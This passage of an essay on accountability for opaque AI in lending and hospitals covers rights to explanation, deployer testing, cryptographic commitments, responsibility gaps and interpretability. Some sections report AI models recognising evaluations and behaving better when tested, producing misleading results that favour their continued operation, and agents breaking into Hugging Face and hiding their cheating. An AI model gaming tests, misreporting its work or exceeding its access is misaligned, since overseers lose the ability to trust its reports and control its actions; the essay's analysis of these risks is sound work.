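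In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) raises a different doubt, that the explanations people want for moral reasons may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead. Defenders of a right to reasons can answer that somebody still has to notice a bad outcome and trace it to the system. Kyle Behm managed this only because a friend knew his score and his father knew the law.

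## The view that deployers should answer for conduct and results

Others would judge the bank on how it chose, tested and monitored its model, and on what happened to its applicants, whether or not it can explain a particular refusal. They would make the deployer responsible for noticing bad outcomes, rather than relying on applicants who happen to have legal help, as Kyle Behm did through his father, a lawyer.

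On this view, not understanding a model does not excuse its deployer. If nobody can explain the model's outputs, the deployer needs better evidence that they are good enough to act on, and should not use the model without it. A bank that has such evidence could use even the most opaque model on the market.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. In his view, engineers understand nearly everything that matters about a bridge, but doctors often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why. Besides aspirin, he cites lithium, which psychiatrists had prescribed for half a century to stabilise patients' moods while its mechanism remained uncertain. He was replying to critics of opaque systems, who often assume that a doctor can explain why a treatment works much as an engineer can explain why a bridge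 stands up.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

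London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a plausible explanation of why it should. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless its defenders can show benefits that make up for the lost accuracy.

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is an awkward case for him. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The ranking was accurate, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. But a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home might have killed people. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate, readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

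London answers that the network correctly predicted who would die under ordinary care and was wrong only as a guide to who needs care most, which is a different question. He wants regulators to approve a system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and hospitals to adopt it only after trials comparing it with ordinary care. This rule is sensible, but someone still has to notice that the two questions differ, which is easier with a readable model. A trial that sent low-ranked patients home would also reveal the mistake, but only after some of them had died.

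The comparison with drugs also makes AI look better tested than it is. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned the drug at random, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. A bank that checks a model against old loans learns only that the model's forecasts fit those records. A vendor can also change a model overnight, while a drug remains the same molecule from year to year.

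London restricts his argument to fields where people lack causal knowledge. It is much less convincing for a welfare office. An official who stops someone's benefits applies a rule that people wrote, and a good average record does not show that the rule covers that person. Even in medicine the argument has limits. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

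### Whether human decision makers are any easier to read

The bank's alternative to a model is usually a loan officer, whose brain is also a black box. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant in the first few seconds and later sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason for the decision. Judges give reasons, but appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest. People also accept weak reasons. In a 1978 experiment, they were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even if it was only that they needed to make copies.

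Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation from deployers, but think it should resemble the reasons people give each other, such as which factors counted and what would have changed the result. An insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. They also want the same standard for people and machines when the stakes are the same. For sensitive decisions such as parole, that means both certification beforehand and regular independent checks on performance.

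Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be just as opaque as machines, but denies that this settles whether both should meet the same standard. He is concerned with what the hidden process might do. Human minds work much alike and change slowly, while AI systems learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change fast. His extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no loan officer would do for any reason, conscious or unconscious. His more ordinary worry is that a racist loan officer discriminates in familiar ways, while a model may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

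Hill is right that the bank cannot simply give a model the trust it places in people. But his argument supports a demand for more evidence, and transparency is only one kind. Testing can also provide evidence. A bank can run a model on ten thousand old applications in an afternoon, then change one detail in each and run them again, which it can't do with a loan officer. However, testers mostly find the failures they thought to look for, and Hill is worried about the ones nobody has thought of.

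Scale also matters, because a bank that replaces 500 loan officers with one model replaces 500 sets of mistakes with one. An applicant wrongly refused by one officer could have tried another branch, but the model will refuse her at every branch. Zerilli and colleagues respond that some human decisions reach as widely, such as a supreme court ruling that binds a whole country, and that the higher stakes justify a higher standard for both. That seems fair, but it means the bank's model should be held to the higher standard that applies to a supreme court, rather than the one that applies to a loan officer.

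### Who is supposed to answer

Holding deployers to account is harder if people describe AI as acting by itself. Salvaggio accuses the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of encouraging that description in its July 2026 report. He compares the report's definition of AI with three earlier ones, two from the OECD and one from the EU's AI Act.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Described as "designed"? |
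|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define them | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No |

The Panel instead described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience. Salvaggio objects that this wording leaves out the people who design, develop and train the systems, and argues that governments will copy the omission into policy because they treat the UN's assessment as a reference point.

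He likes the same report's statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions" and not individual outputs, but he thinks much of the rest undermines it. The finding is narrower than it sounds, because the Panel made it in a chapter on information and democracy, about systems that influence people through targeting, amplification and behavioural design. It is good support for judging a social media company by how it built its feed, but it doesn't establish that deployment decisions cause most wrongful refusals of credit, although the bank's choice of model and cut-off score obviously contributes.

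Salvaggio is right about the wording, but he overstates when he says the Panel erases human responsibility, since its report also discusses the legal accountability of developers and deployers. Dictionaries define cars without mentioning drivers, and nobody blames the car for speeding. Leaving humans out of the definition is riskier for AI only because people already say that "the algorithm decided".

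In February 2026, Secretary-General Guterres called for accountability "so responsibility is never outsourced to an algorithm", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026). He added that people must understand how decisions are made and be able to challenge them. Evidence that a system was deployed carefully is not enough to let them do this.

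### What a deployer would have to show

For the bank, a serious version of this view would require at least the following.

- Tests on its own population. The vendor's figures come from the vendor's data, so the bank has to run the model on its own applicants and report errors separately for different groups. The Panel adds that the thing to evaluate is the deployed system, including the tools, setting and users. If staff can override the model, the bank must test the staff and the model together.
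- Monitoring. The bank keeps comparing forecasts with repayments after launch, and decides in advance what change in the error rate will trigger a review.
- Logs. For each decision, the bank records the version of the model, the data that went in, the output and what any member of staff did with it.
- A route of appeal to someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Successful appeals are also evidence of errors, though a poor count of them, because many people who have a good case never appeal.
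- Power to withdraw the system. A named person can switch it off, and the bank still has people who know how to assess a loan without it.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) present a similar list for AI agents, drawn up with contributors from companies, governments and universities. Its ten principles include auditability, validated deployment, checks while the agent is running and the ability to interrupt it. They observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. This supports judging organisations by their conduct, because it means much of the harm comes from neglecting known precautions rather than from a lack of understanding of the model.

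They also warn that no single organisation can make an agent reliable, because the work is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. The bank can't test for changes its vendor makes without telling it. But it can refuse to sign a contract that allows such changes, and if it signs one, a regulator could reasonably ask why.

A bank might do everything on the list and still wrongly refuse someone. If regulators look only at conduct, the bank has done nothing wrong and the applicant suffers for the mistake. Looking only at results lets a careless bank go unpunished if it has been lucky. The view works better if the bank is penalised for carelessness but has to correct a wrong refusal however careful it was. Otherwise the bank could use its test reports to avoid answering to the applicants the tests were meant to protect.

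### Proving that the bank applied its own rule

Logs are of little use if the bank can edit them. An applicant may also suspect that the bank has one rule for the regulator and another for her. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to exclude this possibility without publishing the rule. Secrecy is sometimes legitimate, since tax cheats could avoid audits if they knew exactly what triggers one. The goal is what the paper calls procedural regularity, meaning that the decision maker fixes its rules in advance and applies them consistently to everyone.

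1. Before taking applications, the bank freezes its rule as a piece of software. From it, the bank computes a short string of characters, *A*, called a cryptographic commitment, along with a secret opening key. It publishes *A* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. *A* works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the rule from it, and the bank has no practical way to find a different rule that fits it.
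2. When someone applies, the bank computes a second commitment, *B*, from the applicant's data.
3. The bank runs the rule and computes a third commitment, *C*, from the decision.
4. The bank issues a zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation that anyone can check. It establishes that

   rule (sealed in *A*) applied to data (sealed in *B*) = decision (sealed in *C*)

   and reveals nothing else about the rule or the data.
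5. If the applicant sues, a court can order the bank to hand over the rule, the data and the keys, and can check them against the published commitments. If the bank cannot or will not open an envelope, the court can assume the worst about what was in it.

To show how the fourth step is possible, Kroll and colleagues describe two millionaires at lunch who agree that the richer one should pay. A zero-knowledge proof lets them find out who is richer without either learning how much money the other has.

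Their full example is the U.S. lottery that grants up to 50,000 visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. The State Department groups applicants by region, ranks each group at random and selects from the top. In 2012, programming errors and lax management led it to announce incorrect lottery results. Some applicants suspect that the department favors its friends, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who see a visa as proof of collaboration.

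Publishing the source code would not help, because the software took fresh random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. Publishing the applicants' names would expose them. Kroll and colleagues would have the department commit to its software and to the applications, then derive every random choice from a single starting number, called a seed. The seed would combine a number the department had fixed beforehand with others outside its control, perhaps drawn at a public ceremony. Anyone could then verify that the committed software had produced the announced winners from the committed applications. The department could still add invented applicants to the pool without invalidating the proof. Preventing that takes further techniques from secure electronic voting.

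The method works even for opaque models, because a bank can commit to any digital file, including a billion weights that nobody understands. The bank could then prove that it had used the same weights for everyone. Northpointe could have used the method to prove that it scored Eric Loomis with the same formula as other defendants without revealing the formula, but Loomis would not have learned how much his twelve arrests counted.

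He also would not have learned whether the formula was any good. Kroll and colleagues say that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy. Machine-learned rules are harder to judge because no one wrote them, so there is no stated policy to compare them with. They suggest that policymakers specify properties the model must have. For instance, a bank could prove that each score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. That proof would be useful, but the model might still disadvantage women through something correlated with sex, such as a career break.

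In practice, a model that updates itself after each decision needs a new commitment each time, and Kroll and colleagues warn that the proofs can be inefficient for some applications. Later cryptographic work by Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) gives examples of committing to a hidden rule and proving that it was used properly, including one in which the rule is never fully revealed.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

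Commitments can show that the bank used the model it tested. How much the tests themselves show is a question of statistics. Suppose the bank runs 3,000 tests and finds no errors. Call the true error rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The bank wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean run became implausible, which by convention means less than 5 per cent likely:

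(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

Dividing three by the number of error-free tests approximates the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, which here is about 0.1 per cent. If the bank makes a million decisions a year, that rate would mean about 1,000 errors.

The bank may make no errors, but 3,000 clean tests can't rule out 1,000 a year with the usual confidence. To lower that bound to ten, the bank would need about 300,000 clean tests. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound from 1,000 to nearly 1,600 errors a year, a rate of about 0.16 per cent.

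Whether 1,000 errors are too many depends on what the bank would do otherwise. If its loan officers make 20,000 mistakes in a million decisions, the model is a great improvement, and London would say that refusing to use it because it is opaque harms thousands of applicants. Each of the 1,000 applicants is still entitled to have someone review the mistake, so the bank has to provide a way to appeal along with the test results.

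### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation depends on several assumptions, all of which real deployments violate to some extent. One is that testers can recognise an error, but the bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Testing on past borrowers therefore provides little information about wrongful refusals, which are the errors that applicants care about.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are 300 applications, each in ten slightly different versions, the model may get all ten versions right for the same reason. In the worst case, the bank has only 300 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound rises to about 1 per cent, or 10,000 errors a year.

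Then the population may change. Suppose the model's error rate is 0.05 per cent for applicants with salaries and 0.4 per cent for the self-employed. If 5 per cent of applicants are self-employed, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 0.4% ≈ 0.07%

which is comfortably below the bound. If a recession pushes many people out of salaried jobs and the self-employed share rises to 40 per cent, the rate becomes

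0.60 × 0.05% + 0.40 × 0.4% = 0.19%

The bank now makes about 1,900 errors a year instead of 700, although the model has not changed and the tests were sound when the bank ran them. Monitoring can catch the increase, but loans take months or years to go bad.

Tests can miss errors in rare cases even if nothing changes. A group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants will contribute about 30 of the 3,000 tests. If those 30 tests find no errors, the upper bound on the group's error rate is still 9.5 per cent, so the model could be wrong about 950 of the 10,000 members who apply each year. Nearly all the errors that the overall figure allows could therefore fall on one small group, and the bank could still truthfully report a flawless test. Testing extra members of small groups would help, but only for groups that someone has thought to count.

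More testing won't solve the problem if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Kroll and colleagues note that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. With language models, the worry is that training produces the ability to recognize a test without any engineer intending it.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), which the Panel cites. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to tell which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This means that, given one random test transcript and one random real one, the model would rate the test as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time. The people tested for comparison scored 0.92. Both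 people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats.

Those results are from early 2025, and the models have improved a lot since. The Panel wrote in July 2026 that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation, though it gave no rates. That month, Casper and Mindermann called behaviour that undermines control, including awareness of evaluations, a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

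The bank's arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That may be true even of a model that can tell them apart. But suppose the model recognised 2,700 of the 3,000 tests and behaved more carefully in those. Only the other 300 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound would again be about 1 per cent. The bank could not reliably tell which 300 they were. If the model recognised every test, the clean record would be compatible with any error rate in real use.

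This is a minor worry for an ordinary credit-scoring model, which receives the same columns of numbers in a test as in real use and so cannot distinguish the two. The worry is greater for a language model that reads whole case files, and greater still for an agent that can inspect the computer it is running on.

A deployer can make tests harder to spot by using real cases. The bank could feed live applications to a language model for three months while its staff made the actual decisions, and then compare the two. Because the applications would come from the bank's current applicants, this also helps with the problem of changing populations. This is harder with an agent, because an agent that sends an email and gets no reply may infer that nobody received it. Casper and Mindermann list tests that still work on a model that can detect them as a research priority, so a deployer cannot yet buy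 one ready-made. Until such tests are available, an agent's clean test record deserves less weight than the formula gives it, and the deployer has to rely more on limiting what the agent can do and on being able to undo its actions.

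## The view that no one can fairly be blamed

A deployer can carefully test, limit and monitor a model, and the model may still hurt someone in a way nobody thought to test for. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame for a harm like this, and they call such cases responsibility gaps.

The argument dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, began with the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for what it does. If it doesn't, the manufacturer does. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the fault lies with its maker. The manual tells operators what to expect, and that is what gives them control. Nobody can write a manual of this kind for a machine that works out its own behaviour. Spelled out, the argument runs:

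1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system acts on rules that its makers did not write, and neither they nor its operators can predict what it will do.
3. So for some harms, no maker or operator had the control or foresight that blame requires.
4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either.
5. So for some harms, nobody does.

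One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at a minimum. But the lift has to make mistakes while it learns, and nobody could have predicted this one.

Matthias said little about premise 4. Sparrow (2007) defended it in *Killer Robots* with the case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argued that blaming the programmers for what the weapon has since learned would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would regret if it turned out to be innocent.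 Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but are too young to answer for them.

Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow, by contrast, concluded that armies should not use the weapons, because he thought a just war requires someone to answer for each death.

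### Whether the premises are true of today's models

The first half of premise 2 is true of every neural network, since no engineer chooses the individual weights. The second half is less certain. Matthias's lift keeps learning while it carries passengers, but most models in banks and hospitals don't learn during use. Their weights stay fixed until the vendor releases a new version, so a deployer can test each version before using it. The deployer will then be surprised mainly by how the model handles inputs unlike those tested.

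AI agents fit the premise better, because their behavior depends on what they read and on messages from other agents. Even so, there were people to hold responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since the company had chosen to reduce the safeguards and some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

Sparrow's version is harder to satisfy because it requires more than unpredictability. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will go astray. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine chooses its own ends in some stronger sense. A credit-scoring model plainly doesn't do this, though philosophers can argue about whether AI agents do. Premise 4 seems to hold as long as nobody can show that models suffer.

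Premise 1 is the most doubtful, because it is unclear how much a person has to foresee. In a footnote, Matthias rejected the reply that makers can foresee errors statistically, arguing that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people often blame each other for harms that could be foreseen only statistically. If a water company stopped disinfecting its supply, nobody would excuse it on the ground that it could not predict which customers would fall ill.

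One of Matthias's own examples counts against his argument. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias says that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm, having done the best anyone could. But the programmer foresaw false alarms and chose them over something worse. If the programmer deserves no blame, it is because he made the right choice, and that would be just as true if he had written every rule by hand.

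### Four gaps at one hospital

In one hypothetical case, a public hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients by urgency. The vendor trained and tested it on records from hospitals that send pregnant women straight to a maternity unit, so the 40,000 test records include no pregnant women. This hospital has no maternity unit. A woman who is seven months pregnant arrives with a headache, pain under her ribs and a blood pressure of 150 over 100. In a pregnant woman, these signs suggest pre-eclampsia, which can be fatal. They would not be an emergency in most adults, and the model ranks her near the bottom of the list. She has a seizure after four hours in the waiting room.

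The vendor's test results told the hospital nothing about her, since they would look the same if the model got every pregnant patient wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people who discuss "the" responsibility gap are treating at least four problems as one. All four could arise at this hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | At the hospital | Does ignorance of the model's internals open it? |
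|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved says they could not have predicted the ranking | Partly |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The doctor cannot tell the woman why she waited | Yes |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain themselves to a public forum | The board cannot tell the health ministry how it sets priorities | Partly |
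| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Nobody thinks it is their job to check whom the vendor tested | No |

Culpability gaps existed before AI. In any large organisation, a harm may result from many small contributions, none of them blameworthy. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI increases the number of people involved, and an opaque model makes it harder to show that any of them knew enough to deserve blame.

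Ignorance of how a system works damages moral accountability more than any other kind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system. Neither she nor its designers can fully understand how it tells a positive case from a negative one, so she can't give her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Public accountability can fail even when the model is simple. When an agency automates its decisions, much of the discretion passes from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies that voters cannot question.

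The harm here resulted from the active responsibility gap, not from opacity. Anyone who had checked the test records would have noticed that none of the patients was pregnant. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this gap to people who don't realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or who lack the skill or motivation to do it.

### Tracing blame to the decision to deploy

People blame drunk drivers for crashes even if the drivers had no control over their cars at that moment, because they had control when they decided to drink. Similarly, the hospital's managers could not control the ranking, but they could control whether to buy the model and where to use it. They deserve blame for not asking which patients the vendor had tested it on, even if nobody can explain how the model produced its answer. The vendor also deserves blame if it sold the model for use on all emergency patients.

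Some philosophers take tracing further. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses an argument by Ezio Di Nucci about a hospital management team that lets a machine divide its budget. If the managers had divided it themselves, they would have been responsible for the result. Di Nucci sees no reason why they should be less responsible for choosing to let a machine do it.

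Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows, and that the first can be blameless even if the second turns out badly. People can fairly be blamed for not knowing about a flaw only if they had some way of finding out. Suppose the vendor had tested the model on pregnant women and every other group a careful tester would think of. The model still underrates patients whose notes a nurse has dictated, because the dictation software spells out numbers as words, and no test record came from a dictated note. The hospital checks its results every week and withdraws the model after the third bad ranking, by which time three patients have been harmed. Tracing responsibility for that harm leads back to a decision that the managers made carefully, on good evidence, and would be right to make again.

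So tracing resolves many supposed gaps, including the pregnant woman's case, but not all. These examples can't show which kind of failure is more common in practice.

### Foreseeing a kind of failure

A critic might say that the dictated notes were foreseeable too, because someone only has to foresee the kind of failure, not the particular patient. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* points out that it is well known that medical AI may struggle with cases outside its training data, and a dictated note is one of those cases.

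It is hard to say whether a failure was foreseeable, because the answer depends on how broadly the kind of failure is described. If "the model will sometimes be wrong" is enough, every failure is foreseeable and every deployer is to blame, but no failure is foreseeable if the description has to name the patient and the day.

Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, think there is no principled way to separate a network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones. Training starts from random weights, takes in data in random order, and ends at one of a vast number of possible models, none of them guaranteed to be the best. The data then change after release. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that developers must be responsible for all of a network's outputs or none. But they don't think this creates a new responsibility gap, because human brains also start from a random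 genetic draw and learn from experiences in no particular order. If nobody can determine what is foreseeable for networks, the same is true for people, and the problem lies with the ordinary idea of responsibility.

Defenders of this view cite facts about training that show no one can predict every output, but some outputs may still be predictable. They also count an event as foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable, which is too strict. A landlord who blocks a fire escape doesn't think a fire is probable on any given night, but tenants would still blame him if one broke out.

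A better test is whether the description was specific enough to act on. A hospital that reads "No pregnant women in the test data" knows to have a midwife or doctor assess pregnant patients instead. A hospital that reads "May fail on unfamiliar inputs" knows to monitor the results and keep a way to overrule the model, but not which patients to worry about. The hospital with the dictated notes had taken those general precautions. (In negligence cases, courts ask the related question of whether the kind of harm was foreseeable.) On this test, Matthias's gap remains only where a deployer took the precautions that the available knowledge supported and the harm happened anyway.

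### Whether the remaining gap is real, and whether it matters

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, if people can trace the harm to someone, that person can answer for it. If they can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, so there is no gap.

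This removes the gap largely by definition. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, shows that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but there is no gap because nobody needs to be. Tigard is right that the absence alone does not prove there is a gap, but the families of the three patients may still need something that nobody is in a position to give them.

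Tigard's other, more useful argument is that human decisions are opaque too, as Zerilli and colleagues also point out, yet people still have to answer for them. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* applies this view to medicine, treating opacity as one more thing for doctors to consider before they use a system. The argument rules out the excuse "I couldn't see inside it", but it doesn't help with a failure that no amount of consideration would have revealed.

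Peter Königs, by contrast, accepts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but doubts that they are worth worrying about. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about words, since Königs could say "absence" instead of "gap". The important question is what people lose when no one deserves blame.

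Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, that victims are less likely to receive compensation, and that people who are angry but have no proper target may turn on a scapegoat. The loss of a reason to be careful is serious if careless hospitals can pass as careful ones, but blaming a hospital that was careful would not make the next one safer. An insurance fund can compensate the patients without finding anyone at fault. The scapegoat is likely to be the nurse who let the ranking stand, who may have had little chance of catching the mistake.

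Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts this if the risk is as low as technology allows. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, likewise hold that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while the standard for AI is still disputed. This reply is good for now but will weaken as testing standards improve.

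### Answering without being at fault

Kiener thinks the patients need answers more than they need someone to blame. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and go home. The parents are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

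This works well for opaque systems, because people can answer for a harm without explaining in detail how it came about. The hospital's managers can say why they bought the model, what they checked, what they missed and what they have changed, without knowing what any of its weights does. If the inquiry reveals carelessness, blame can follow.

It also produces far too many people who have to answer. The vendor's engineers, its testers, the managers and the doctor on duty all contributed and had a duty to guard against dangerous rankings. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance. The families cannot question everybody, and picking one person would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener proposes that someone step forward and take responsibility, which gives the families permission to hold that person answerable. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens similarly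 propose "blank check" responsibility for military robots, under which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility for whatever the robots do.

A hospital could adopt this now by having its medical director sign to accept responsibility for the model before it goes live. Sparrow worried that an officer would suffer unfairly for what a machine did. Agreeing freely to take responsibility partly addresses that worry, provided the hospital doesn't press a junior manager into signing. But the signature does little if the director risks nothing by signing. Accountability in Bovens's sense includes the possibility of consequences, so an apology alone falls short of it.

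### Gaps that someone might welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. Whichever one the doctor chooses, she fails someone she had a duty to save, and she may feel guilty for years. Danaher calls this a tragic choice. She could leave the decision to a colleague, but then the colleague would bear the burden. A machine could make the choice without distress, but people benefit from this only if they don't then blame a human for the outcome.

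Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices. He warns that people who delegate too many of them may lose the ability to make moral decisions. Organisations may also use machines to disguise their own choices, so he wants open discussion beforehand of whether a choice really is tragic. He suggests social insurance funds for serious harms that nobody anticipated.

None of this excuses the ranking of the pregnant woman. Her case was urgent and the model ranked it wrongly, which is a mistake and not a tragic choice. Where two patients have equal claims, Danaher thinks a doctor who chose between them would arguably not be responsible for the outcome either. Letting a machine choose then spares the doctor distress without removing any blame she would have deserved.

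Danaher also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs involved, which is a hard condition for an opaque model to meet. Anyone can see that a lottery between two equal patients is fair. But he prefers machines to lotteries for more complicated choices, such as dividing money among hospitals, where he wants the competing claims weighed. It would be hardest to tell whether an opaque model had weighed the right things in those choices.

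### Whether warnings make deployers more to blame

Since the UN Advisory Body's statement in 2024, deployers can hardly claim to be surprised that AI models are unpredictable. This could count for or against them.

Sparrow writes that if a manufacturer discloses that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle anyway assume the responsibility. Matthias partly agrees, since he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without disclosing their dangers in the manual. But in the case of the cancer-detection system, whose limits were known in advance, he says that society as a whole had decided to accept a risky technology for its benefits. If he is right, a well-publicised warning can spread responsibility so widely that no particular person is responsible.

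How a vendor's warning affects blame depends on what the deployer must do to heed it. If the vendor had stated prominently that it had never tested the model on pregnant women, the hospital would have been much more culpable, because it could have avoided using the model on them with a simple change of procedure. The vendor would have been less culpable, unless it knew that the hospital meant to use the model on them anyway.

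A general warning that models are unpredictable has a smaller effect. It removes the excuse for failing to monitor the model or for having no way to overrule it, but it doesn't make a hospital culpable for the dictated notes. Similarly, a leaflet that mentions unknown side effects doesn't make a doctor culpable for one that nobody had yet discovered.

The appeal to society's acceptance is weaker than it looks, because nobody asked the pregnant woman whether she accepted the risk, and she had no other emergency department to go to. A hospital that defends itself by saying "everyone knows these systems are unpredictable" also admits that it knew, so it has to show what precautions it took in response.

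## The view that models can be made readable, and how far that has got

A hospital that calls a failure unpredictable assumes that nobody could have found the fault by inspecting the model beforehand. That assumption is true of most large models today, but many interpretability researchers expect this to change. They see ignorance of models' internals as an unsolved scientific problem, and think solving it is the best response to the Advisory Body's complaint.

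In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for making models readable. He said training could unintentionally give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. Nobody had solid evidence of this from real-world use, but nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts either, so the debate over the danger remained theoretical. This was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. Amodei also gave a reason that applies directly to the bank, which is that lenders legally required to explain their mortgage decisions can't use a model that nobody can explain.

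Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting that goal would take less than full understanding, just as a doctor doesn't need to know how the brain produces speech to find a tumour on a brain scan.

There are reasons to think the problem is solvable. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), points out that people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. AI researchers already have all of a network's numbers, whereas biologists struggle to measure what happens in a living cell. If Amodei is right, "nobody understands these models" will eventually stop being a valid excuse, and a bank that cannot explain a refusal some years from now may simply not have examined its model.

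### Linear probes

The simplest method tests whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, contain a particular piece of information. Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications and recommend a decision. The applications don't state the applicant's sex, but the bank wants to know whether the model infers it from other details.

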